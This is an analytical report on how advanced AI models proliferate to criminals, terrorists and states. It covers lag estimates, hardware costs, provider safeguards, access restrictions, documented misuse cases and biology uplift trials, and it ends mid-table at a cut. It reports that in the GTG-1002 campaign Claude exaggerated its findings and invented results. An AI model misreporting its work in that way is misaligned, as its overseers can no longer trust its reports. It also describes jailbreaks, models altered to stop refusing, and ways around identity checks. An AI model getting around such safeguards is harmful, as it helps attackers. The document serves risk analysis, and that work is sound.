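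AISI compares open models with closed ones, while CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. Both found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking, four months after Opus 4.6 was released. Defenders can use AISI's figure to estimate how soon attackers may be able to download a model with a given ability, and the American government can use CAISI's to estimate how close a rival is.

A single figure can measure both how far open models trail closed ones and how far China trails the United States only because the best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese and the best Chinese models have mostly been open-weight. News reports often switch between the two gaps without mentioning this. Mozilla's report compares open models with closed ones, but the Tom's Hardware headline, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, presents the result as a gap between China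 and the United States.

The shortcut worked fairly well until spring 2026, because the Chinese models that outsiders could test but not download were no better than the ones they could download. In Epoch AI's table, Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba sold without publishing its weights, scored 144.9 in September 2025, while an open-weight model that Alibaba had published in July scored 145.8. In spring 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, also available only through an API, scored 149.1, below Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6.

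The open-weight lag would no longer match China's lag if Chinese developers kept the weights of their best models private. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 and again sold only access to it, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). If Qwen4-Max clearly outperforms K3.1 Pro in independent tests, the open-weight lag will overstate how far China is behind.

They would also separate if developers removed dangerous abilities before publishing. Moonshot did this with K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). By the company's own figures in Metro Libre, the published model solves 81% of the problems in a hard hacking test and an unrestricted version solves 90.5%, so the published model fails twice as often. A criminal who downloads K3.1 Pro gets the weaker version, but the Chinese government might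 be able to obtain the stronger one.

If every Chinese developer stopped publishing weights in December 2026 but kept training at the same pace, China would stay about three months behind the United States. Everyone else could still use K3.1 Pro, but its lag would grow by a day every day. If American open-weight developers stayed 177 days behind the frontier, as Ergo was on 3 December, they would reach K3.1 Pro's level in late February 2027. From then on, the best downloadable model would be about six months behind. If the Americans stopped publishing weights too, the best downloadable model would be 15 months behind by December 2027.

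If an American company such as Amazon published the weights of a model as good as Claude Fable 5.2, the open-weight lag would fall to a few weeks, but the Chinese lag would stay the same because no Chinese developer would have trained a better model.

Neither lag includes private models, which may have reached the same scores earlier, as Raschka notes. This omission matters little when assessing the risk from criminals, who can't download private models, but it could be the most important one when comparing great powers.

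### The machines for a very large model

How much memory Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters need depends on how many bits the user stores for each one.

| Bits per parameter | Size of the weights | 80-gigabyte chips needed for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 70 |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 35 |
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 18 |
| 2 | 0.7 terabytes | 9 |

These numbers leave no room for anything besides the weights. A model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and K3 can handle up to a million tokens at once. AI chips usually come in servers of eight, so a realistic minimum at four bits is three servers, or 24 chips, with about half a terabyte to spare. Newer chips have more memory. Five with 288 gigabytes each could hold the same weights, so one server of eight would be enough.

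Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, which works out to $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. Buying 24 chips would therefore cost between $720,000 and $1.2 million. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost $48 an hour, or about $420,000 for a year of continuous use. Compared with renting continuously, buying would take roughly 1.7 to 2.9 years to pay off, before electricity and staff. An actor that needs the model for a month should rent, while a ministry that fears losing access or has secrets to protect may prefer to buy.

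A small group with $50,000 couldn't buy these machines, but it could rent them for about 43 days. The purchase price therefore overstates the barrier for an actor that needs the model only briefly. The group would still need someone who could set up a model across three servers, and a cloud company willing to rent to it.

For most users, paying a hosting company per token is cheaper than running a private copy. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro. One person who rented 24 chips for $48 an hour and generated 50 tokens a second would get 180,000 tokens an hour, at about $267 per million. The hosting company can charge less because each time its chips read the weights from memory, they use them for many customers at once. Someone who keeps a private copy busy with many tasks at once can close much of this difference, but a person who asks one question at a time will pay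 far more than the hosting price in exchange for privacy.

The model can also run slowly on cheaper hardware. K3.1 Pro is a "mixture of experts", meaning it has many specialised parts and uses only a few for each token. About 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time. At four bits per parameter, the machine has to read about 52 gigabytes to produce one token, although it must keep all 1.4 terabytes accessible.

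The speed then depends on how fast the machine can read the weights. A large server that keeps them in ordinary memory and reads 500 gigabytes a second could produce at most about ten tokens a second, or a million tokens in 28 hours. A desktop computer that reads them from a fast solid-state drive at 10 gigabytes a second would need about five seconds per token, or 60 days per million. The desktop might be fast enough for a few important questions, but not for an attack that takes tens of millions of tokens.

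### Models that fit on one graphics card

A gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold less than 2% of Kimi K3's weights at four bits each. Its owner has to use a much smaller model, which is further behind the frontier. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

A newer model in Epoch AI's table fits this estimate. Qwen 3.5 Flash, Alibaba's hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025, so the small model was at least ten months behind. At four bits its weights would take 17.5 gigabytes and fit on the card, though the comparison assumes that compression did little harm. For a small group that wants to avoid both hosting companies and rented servers, a lag of about a year is therefore more relevant than the three or four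 months usually quoted.

The gap in scores between small and large models varies. A related Alibaba model with 397 billion parameters scored only 1.2 points more than Qwen 3.5 Flash, but the smaller versions of GPT-5.4, mini and nano, scored 7 and 10 points less than the full model. Small models can generally store fewer facts, which matters for specialised subjects. They may also make slightly more mistakes per step, which matters most in long tasks.

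Compression keeps all of a model's parameters but stores each one less precisely. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at eight bits instead of 16, which appears to be how Z.ai itself serves the model. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two science and mathematics tests, so halving the memory seems to have reduced performance little. But those tests have short answers and might not reveal small errors that build up over a long attack. Storing parameters at four bits or fewer saves more memory but usually reduces performance more, by an amount that depends on the model and the method.

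### Paying for longer answers and more attempts

Two actors with the same weights can get very different results, because longer reasoning and repeated attempts use more tokens, which favours the actor with more compute.

AISI's costs per attempt were low. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A small group could afford any of these. It could also make repeated attempts, which partly makes up for a weaker model. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

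1 − (1 − p)^n.

Kimi K3 took over the simulated network in one attempt out of ten. If its true success rate is 10%, 22 attempts would give it a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, and they would cost about $1,000 at GLM-5.2's price per run. A model that succeeds seven times in ten needs two attempts to reach the same chance. Ten attempts are a very small sample, so Kimi K3's true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%.

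The formula also assumes that failed attempts don't hurt the actor's chances and that the actor can recognise a success. Both are true in a simulation without alarms, but on a real network the first few failures might alert the defenders. A novice who asks for 22 versions of a laboratory procedure may be unable to tell which one works, so extra attempts help the novice less than they help a hacker, who can see whether a break-in succeeded.

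More tokens don't always help, either. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

Where extra compute helps, great powers and large companies can use far more of it. A state with a cluster of 100,000 chips of 80 gigabytes each could run about 4,000 copies of K3.1 Pro at once, and each copy could make many attempts in parallel. A small group with $50,000 could run one copy for six weeks.

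## Judging what an actor can do with a model it holds or rents

Criminals, like most other users, seem to prefer renting a model to running their own copy. According to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, most documented criminal use of AI has so far involved closed models on their developers' servers.

The documented cases probably understate the misuse of open-weight models. A developer can monitor its hosted model and report how customers misuse it, but it can't see what people do with downloaded copies.

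### How a provider can limit its customers

In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper describes the safeguards available to a company that hosts its own model. The company can leave hazardous research out of the training data and train the model to refuse harmful requests. Good refusal training usually takes over a million hours of chip time, because the developer has to search for prompts that trick the model and train against them. Separate programs can check prompts, replies and long series of actions. The company can also track each user and quietly restrict anyone who asks more than a couple of questions about biological hazards.

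Casper thinks these safeguards are strong when a company uses all of them well. Anthropic is more cautious in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It suspects that no provider can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Testers had found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic expected someone eventually would. It therefore tried to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find and began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

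Watching users over time matters because dangerous users are rare. Suppose a service has 300 million users, 300 of whom are planning serious harm, and its monitor flags 99% of those 300 and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 297 dangerous users and about 300,000 harmless ones. If the provider acted only against users flagged on two separate occasions, and the errors were independent, it would act against about 294 dangerous users and 300 harmless ones.

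In practice, a monitor's errors aren't independent, since the same virologist or security tester would set it off again and again. Identity checks help because a provider that knows a customer is a university laboratory can allow requests it would refuse from a stranger. Zhang gives Anthropic's identity verification for Claude users as an example.

Identity checks work best against a person acting alone under their own name. An intelligence agency can set up a company with real employees, and a criminal can buy someone else's account. Account holders can also pass access on to people the provider never checked, as grey-market resellers do when they supply Claude to Chinese customers.

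A provider that withdraws access can interrupt a hacker who needs the model every day for weeks, but not someone who needed one answer and has already received it. Providers also can't easily recognise a harmful project when a user splits it into innocent-looking parts across several accounts or companies.

### Holding back Mythos Preview

Anthropic used a stricter limit for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and chose the customers itself. The first Glasswing partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. It wanted these defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

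The need for a head start was plausible. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Anthropic's report that the model, working on its own, had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. But a partner that finds a flaw still has to write a patch, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. A hospital with old computers and no security staff might never do so. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest the immediate problem may be that frontier models find flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

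Selective release also affected each class of actor differently. It kept ordinary criminals and small firms away from the model, but it did not stop a rival state or company from training its own. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, made a similar jump in hacking ability the same month. Defenders in allied governments outside the programme had to rely on the partners' repairs.

### The June 2026 directive

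By June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking and kept the more specialised Mythos 5 for approved institutions. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the US government about both models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

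The licence requirement covered people abroad, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply at short notice, Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note from the American law firm Greenberg Traurig.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, which essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the technique revealed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. This account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its products back on sale. The government published no criteria for its decision, so outsiders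 can't weigh its side.

On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic restored international access to Fable 5 with tighter safeguards on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter.

Legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski describe this as the first time the United States enforced export controls on access to a running model. Earlier controls covered chip shipments or transfers of model weights, and American law had not generally treated foreigners' remote use of American software as an export.

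Businesses in allied countries had built the models into their daily work, and some of that work stopped mid-task. They usually had no claim under their contracts. Their contingency plans covered a supplier that failed, but not one that was working normally and was legally required to cut them off. France's president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

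Allied states kept the older models throughout and regained Fable 5 within three weeks, so they lost fairly little in practice. The greater damage was to their confidence that access would continue, especially as an executive order that month created a standing process for the US government to review frontier models before release. Woodward and Rogoyski add that China could also restrict its own companies' future models.

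The directive sorted users by nationality, which is a poor guide to their abilities or intentions. A criminal could switch to another model that found the same flaws, and a state with its own frontier developers could keep using their models. The users who depended most on Fable 5 had no model of their own and did not want to break the rules.

### What hackers got from the models

Four cases show how much models have helped hackers with different resources. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the GTG-1002 campaign, which Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. In August 2025, Anthropic had reported that one criminal used Claude to extort money from at least 17 organisations. In February 2026, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking criminal, or a small group of them, had used commercial AI services to help break into more than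 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The fourth case comes from a May 2026 Google report, which RUSI summarises.

| Case | What the model supplied | What the people already had |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, a state-sponsored group | 80–90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets, including finding and exploiting flaws, collecting passwords and sorting stolen data | Chosen targets, a framework for directing the model, open-source hacking tools, and staff to make key decisions and check results |
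| The extortionist, one person | Scouting, help with break-ins, sorting of stolen files, suggested ransoms and threatening notes | Enough skill to direct a coding agent, and a way to collect payment |
| The firewall break-ins, one person or a small group | Attack plans, scripts and a way to work through many targets at once | Limited technical skill, a financial motive, and targets with weak passwords |
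| The criminals in Google's report | Help in developing an exploit for a previously unknown flaw | A plan for using the exploit against many victims |

The 80–90% figure for GTG-1002 measures the model's share of the work, which isn't the same as uplift. If a model does 80–90% of a job, the same staff can in principle do five to ten times as much. In practice the gain would be smaller, because Claude exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so people had to check them. Only a small number of intrusions succeeded. A state could probably have attacked these targets without AI, but it would have needed more staff or more time.

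The two small-scale cases suggest a different kind of uplift. Attacking 17 organisations, or several hundred firewalls, would normally take more people than these criminals appear to have had. Anthropic also described a British ransomware seller who seemed unable to write important parts of his product without Claude. The model supplied skill he lacked, whereas for GTG-1002 it mostly replaced labour.

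Until spring 2026, AI seemed mainly to help attackers exploit ordinary carelessness faster. The campaigns that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed relied on unpatched software, default passwords and exposed services, and Amazon's firewall attacker moved on when a target had better defences. If that were always true, an organisation with good basic security would have little to fear.

Google's case is more worrying because victims can't patch a flaw that nobody has reported. Google assessed with high confidence that the criminals had used AI to develop the exploit, but this doesn't establish how much of the work the model did or whether the criminals could have managed without it. Criminals bought and found unknown flaws before they had AI. The case is good evidence that models can contribute to such attacks, but weaker evidence that models have enabled people without expertise to carry them out.

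Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also found in March 2026 that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. This is a serious problem for a spy who wants to stay in a network for years, but less of one for an extortionist, who needs to stay hidden only until he has copied the files and then reveals himself to demand payment.

### How an armed group used chatbots

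Terrorists have also used rented models for conventional violence. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports on interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who described using major frontier models since 2023 to help operate captured weapons, make bombs deadlier, study failed attacks and protect their communications. Some said AI had helped them learn to arm drones. Juelich also mentions that the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, used Claude Code instead of a software engineer to write guidance software for a rocket.

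Boko Haram and the Houthis don't fit the "small group" class. Boko Haram already had fighters, weapons and commanders, and the Houthis run something close to a state, so both could test a model's advice and use it repeatedly. A newly formed cell with a subscription to the same model would have to find weapons and people first.

The interviews are valuable because few researchers can reach such people, but they don't measure uplift. Former members may remember AI as more useful than it was, and nobody knows how the same units would have done with only manuals and internet searches. Juelich writes that these cases have not reached the mass-casualty level that AI developers and security services warn about.

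She also reports a test by the US Government Accountability Office, published on 18 November 2026, in which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. This is evidence that the safeguards on widely used rented models have gaps. But the investigators didn't have to gather materials, avoid the police or carry out the plans, so the test doesn't show how many would-be attackers could do those things.

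### Why good answers may not produce results in a laboratory

Acting on a model's advice in biology requires getting materials, using equipment and noticing when living cells are not behaving as expected. Two studies published in 2026 reached apparently opposite conclusions about how much a model helps a novice do this.

Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices between June and August 2025, and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Participants performed harmless tasks in a real laboratory that together represented the steps of producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

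These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more or one fewer success would have changed the result noticeably. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 in favour of the AI group. A model that nearly doubled the completion rate could therefore have produced this result by chance.

The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest of these differences was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. After pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but it does not rule out a modest one.

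The other study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, took place entirely on computers. Novices answered difficult questions relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Scores from experts who used only the internet were available for four of the tests, and novices with AI beat them on three. Nearly 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting the information despite the models' safeguards.

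Both results can be right. The second study tested questions that people struggle to answer from the internet, whereas the laboratory tasks also required practical skill. Suppose a novice with correct instructions can carry them out only 7% of the time. If the novice finds correct instructions 90% of the time with the internet and 99% of the time with a model, the completion rates are 6.3% and 6.9%. The model has removed nine-tenths of the mistakes in the instructions, but a trial of 153 people would be too small to detect the improvement in completion.

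In this example, practical skill is the main barrier. If the internet usually gave wrong instructions, a better model would make a much larger difference. Knowledge may therefore matter more in specialised projects than in well-documented tasks, and a trial on one kind of work can't show how much a model would help with the other.

The date of the trial also matters, because a model from late 2026 may be better at diagnosing a failed experiment from a photograph, and users may have learned to ask better questions. In the computer study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting all the help they could from the models. Mythos Preview has probably crossed Anthropic's threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training, so results from mid-2025 are only limited reassurance about current models.

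### Why weapons programmes needed organisations

Even people with practical skill have found biological weapons hard to make. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that state and terrorist programmes depended on know-how shared within stable teams. Specialists had to work side by side, discuss failures and keep what they had learned when somebody left. Good managers made this easier, but secrecy limited who could talk to whom.

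The Soviet Union had ample money and thousands of specialists, but it still took several years to set up anthrax production at a new plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan. The plant had written instructions and staff with experience of the weapon, so the slow transfer suggests that instructions were not enough.

Aum Shinrikyo had both money and trained scientists. It killed 13 people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its earlier attempts to use biological weapons caused no known deaths. Because the sect chose people partly for loyalty and divided its work to keep it secret, its money and scientists didn't give it the kind of team that Ouagrham-Gormley describes.

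This history may be a worse guide now than it was in 2014. Someone whose experiment fails can now ask a model what might have gone wrong and what to check next, which they can't do with a written procedure. A model can also supply knowledge that would otherwise take several specialists, so a project may need fewer people. A smaller team has less to coordinate and fewer members who might go to the police. A model may therefore reduce the need for an organisation, even if it doesn't teach anyone how to run one.

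Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* concedes that terrorists after 9/11 experimented only with crude weapons of low lethality, but argues that AI and synthetic biology will probably let them create pathogens in ways that earlier militants couldn't. It points out that terrorists are often well educated. Aum's members were too, so education alone can't make the difference. The argument depends on how well models can replace practical experience, and Hong and colleagues found in 2025 that models help with that only modestly.

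### Which barriers fall, and for whom

Warnings about AI often list criminals, terrorists and hostile states together, as a Cambridge study does, according to Anadolu Agency's summary. The same model may help all of them, but they start out lacking different things.

For a small group, a model most clearly reduces the shortage of knowledge and skilled labour. It can write code, translate, explain a technical paper and draft a plan, so one person can do work that used to need several. It doesn't supply restricted materials, laboratory equipment, safe premises or a way to launder money. A novice may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer. These barriers are low for online extortion, where the attacker needs little besides a computer, and high for biological weapons.

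A state usually has what the model doesn't supply, such as intelligence services that know which targets matter, equipped laboratories, and experts who can correct the model's mistakes. The model may therefore fill a state's last gap, while a small group would still have others. It may also fill the only gap in a well-funded team that lacks a rare specialist, which is the case Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers.

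One actor can therefore gain more than another in relative terms but less in absolute terms. Suppose a model raises a small group's chance of success in its one planned cyberattack from 1% to 5%. It also raises a leading state's success rate from 40% to 50% in 100 major operations a year, a number RAND considers feasible for the top cyber powers. The group's chance of success increases fivefold and the state's by only a quarter, but the state can expect ten more successful operations a year, while the group can expect only 0.04 more successful attacks.

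Someone concerned about rivalry between great powers should give more weight to the state's ten operations. For mass-casualty terrorism, the small group's gain may matter more. Several states have long been able to kill large numbers of people and have mostly held back, partly because they fear retaliation. A small group that wants to cause such harm may not share that fear, so even a small chance that it succeeds could be a new danger.

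States can also get around limits on rented models more easily. A government with AI developers in its country can ask them for a version without the public safeguards, and other governments can at least run an open-weight model at scale. A criminal using a stolen account gets the version with safeguards, and only until the provider notices.

### Belfer's predictions about AI-enabled terrorism

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), written for Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine falsifiable predictions. Juelich co-wrote it, so her Boko Haram research is not fully independent support for those predictions. In the Harvard Gazette, Casper defines a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

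The numbers are clear, but "AI-enabled" is harder to define. An established group could kill 50 people with a bomb after asking a chatbot about the route to the target. If that counts, the first event may come soon, and we would learn little from it about what models make possible. A stricter definition would count an attack only if it would probably have failed, or been much smaller, without the model. This is the test that matters for uplift, though investigators would find it difficult to apply.

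Casper predicts that the first major event will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. Closed models still account for most of the documented misuse, but they won't necessarily be behind the worst case, because a careful attacker has good reasons to avoid a company that keeps records. Casper says that the website Hugging Face hosts about 15,000 models that people have altered to stop them from refusing harmful requests, and that altering one costs a few thousand dollars at most.

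This prediction is harder to disprove than it seems. An attack that used a well-guarded closed model would prove it wrong, but any model that helps to kill 50 people will look poorly guarded afterwards. A fair test would need a list, made before the attack, of which closed models count as well guarded.

Other researchers expect slower change. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many predicted threats remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effects to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Boko Haram's reported use of AI fits this view well. But chatbots are also cheap and easy to adapt, so terrorists' preference for such technology gives more reason to doubt that they will use AI to design pathogens than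 that they will use it to plan attacks. Broekaret and Clarke similarly think that tools which make attacks easier to plan and prepare are especially useful to decentralised movements such as al-Qaeda and the Islamic State.

Casper gives a more definite date for hacking. He says open models stay about six months behind closed ones, so an open-weight model might match Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in cyber capability by around Christmas 2026. Epoch AI's October estimate of a six- to seven-month lag in hacking makes this plausible, if slightly early. But a developer can weaken a model's hacking skills before publishing it, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. If the prediction comes true, small groups will be able to download a very capable hacking tool that no provider can withdraw, but we would learn almost nothing from this about when they could make a biological weapon.

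## Testing the argument that proliferation is inevitable

People who think AI will spread whatever governments do have a serious argument. Training a model to a given level of capability gets cheaper every year. Once one developer shows that something is possible, others have a reason to build it and some idea of how. Export controls and better security can slow them down but can't stop them for good. If every control eventually fails, a country that adopts one gives up research and sales for no lasting benefit, so control is pointless.

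The argument's steps before its conclusion are mostly right, at least for actors with plenty of money. But the conclusion follows only if delaying proliferation has no value, an assumption people rarely defend. The argument can also seem stronger than it is because its terms change meaning partway through.

### Five changes of meaning

An argument that proliferation is inevitable may offer evidence only about rival states, then conclude that everyone will get dangerous models. China can train models close to the best American ones because it has large companies, experienced engineers and data centres. A criminal gang has none of these, so evidence that China will catch up isn't evidence that the gang will. Someone can consistently believe both that export controls won't stop China from building a dangerous model and that good security and restricted access could keep such a model from criminals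 for years.

The level of capability that the argument refers to can also change. By the time a small firm can afford to train a model at today's frontier level, the leaders will have better ones. So even if small firms will get today's capabilities, it doesn't follow that they will catch up with the leaders. Gundlach and colleagues argue, though, that the remaining gap may hardly matter on some measures.

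People can also mistake cheap access to AI for the ability to build it. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese scholars, Kyle Chan writes that a few hundred dollars is enough to use models that outperform nearly all human programmers, but this money pays only for access. In the same collection, Zheng Lefeng describes AI as neither centralised nor hard to enter, and later writes that most frontier models and computing infrastructure are in two countries. Both statements can be true because the first is about using AI and the second is about building it.

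A claim that proliferation will happen eventually can turn into a claim that it will happen soon. A group with $10,000 might wait three to fifteen years to train a model of today's frontier level, depending on how fast costs fall. Hospitals could replace most of their vulnerable computers in fifteen years, but probably not in three. A prediction with no date also can't be proved wrong, and someone pressed for a date may give one that applies to an actor that will reach that level much sooner.

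Finally, people may call proliferation inevitable when it depends on large companies publishing their models. Small groups can download strong models within months only because perhaps a dozen companies choose to publish them, and governments can influence that choice. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed adding AI models to its list of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft's thresholds include two trillion parameters, 10^26 training operations and a place among the world's top ten models on relevant leaderboards, as Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. The rules would not cover access through apps and APIs.

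The draft rules did not immediately stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Nineteen days after the draft appeared, Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. It is also unclear what would count as exporting a model. But if the final rules cover published weights and officials refuse licences, people outside China may have to wait much longer for the next strong model they can download.

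### Four influential claims

In April 2023, a Google engineer, named by Fortune (2023) as Luke Sernau, argued in an internal memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open-source developers. He wrote that the barrier to training and experimentation had dropped from the output of a major research organisation to "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop". Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and said they disagreed with it.

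Most of his evidence is about adapting a model that a large company had already trained. Somebody leaked Meta's LLaMA in March 2023, and within weeks people had turned it into chatbots such as Vicuna, for $300, and Koala, for $100. One project adapted LLaMA within hours on a single gaming graphics card. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small correction to the original weights and leaves the weights themselves unchanged. The correction to a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights can be the product of two smaller grids, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, so training adjusts about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

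The memo does include language models trained from scratch, but Cerebras, a company that makes AI chips, trained them. Sernau's evidence therefore supports the claim that individuals can adapt models, but not that they can build them. He had better evidence about rival companies, since Google's researchers regularly left for those companies and took their knowledge with them.

Sernau also called Google and OpenAI's control over how people used AI "a fiction" because anyone with forbidden aims could pick a free model instead. That is true only for tasks that free models can do, and in October 2026 the best of them were still six to seven months behind at hacking. His prediction that open models would eventually overtake closed ones had not come true by early December 2026. By then, the strongest open models came from well-funded companies, not from people with laptops.

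Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, argues more broadly in the opening of his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* (excerpted by Porchlight Books, 2024) that almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use, and that "ultimately it proliferates, far and wide". He warns that AI and synthetic biology could empower many kinds of "bad actors", and that containing these technologies appears impossible.

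His historical examples run from pickaxes to phones and planes, and they mostly show ordinary people coming to use a technology over decades or centuries. They are weak evidence of how soon a terrorist group could have a frontier model. Anyone who can pay the fare can fly, but very few companies can build an airliner, and airports still search the passengers. His choice of "foundational" technologies also favours his conclusion, because a technology that stayed rare would hardly count as foundational. Nuclear weapons, for example, have existed for more than eighty years, and only nine states have them.

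Suleyman says decisions made at the source "can still shape outcomes", so he doesn't conclude that control is pointless. But he sets a high bar for containment, which *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025) defines as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage. Next Big Idea Club's *The Coming Wave*, a summary of the book, calls proliferation "the default", which is a better word than "inevitable" because people can change a default. A reviewer for NDU Press (2025) takes the book to mean that almost anyone could eventually use American or Chinese advances, and concludes that containment has to be international.

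**Zuckerberg's letter.** In July 2024, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg defended publishing model weights in a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Unlike most people who make such arguments, he separates individuals and small groups from states with vast resources. He expects governments and large institutions to keep small actors in check by running similar models on more compute. He argues that closing American models wouldn't keep China from getting them, because China is good at espionage and a model fits on a portable drive.

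China could plausibly steal a model, but most small groups probably could not, so publishing one gives them something they would otherwise lack. For small groups, Zuckerberg's case therefore depends on defending against them. That case is strongest when the defender is a large company that can use many copies of a model to fix its own software. A hospital with old computers gains little from the government having more chips than the attacker.

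A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Nolan reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (2025). He treated publication as Meta's choice, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the strongest models will become public whatever anyone does.

**"China will do it anyway."** In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and the heads of several rivals agreed. US House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that the country couldn't have a moratorium without losing its edge over China, according to a Reuters report cited in Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026).

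Both men were talking about China and frontier AI. They claimed that restraint would make the United States lose its lead, not that it would achieve nothing. A pause could let China overtake the United States and still make American models safer. Amodei takes that risk seriously too, and called the possibility that China might not slow down the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal.

An article in the online journal Just Security comes closer to calling restraint useless, arguing that shutting down American open-weight development "likely could not slow Chinese progress" and would push other countries towards Chinese models. This argument is sound for China, because Chinese developers already publish stronger models than American developers do. It doesn't settle whether withholding American models would limit what criminals could download. Withholding Amazon's Ergo would hardly have affected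 criminals if Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was better for their purposes, but it might have mattered if Ergo was better at hacking, an ability Moonshot had deliberately weakened in K3.1 Pro.

Lawfare rejects a related assumption that it sees in American policy, that the United States can't risk regulating AI because China won't. China's draft export rules are some evidence for Lawfare's view, since they would restrict China's own developers. But a government can restrict exports while its companies train new models as fast as before, so the draft doesn't show that China would join a slowdown.

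### A verdict on the test sentence

We can now test the earlier claim that "Once one laboratory has a capability, everyone will have it within a year." The capability we use is taking over The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, at least once in ten attempts. The year starts in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made their large jump in hacking ability.

| Actor | Evidence by early December 2026 | Is the sentence true by April 2027? |
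|---|---|---|
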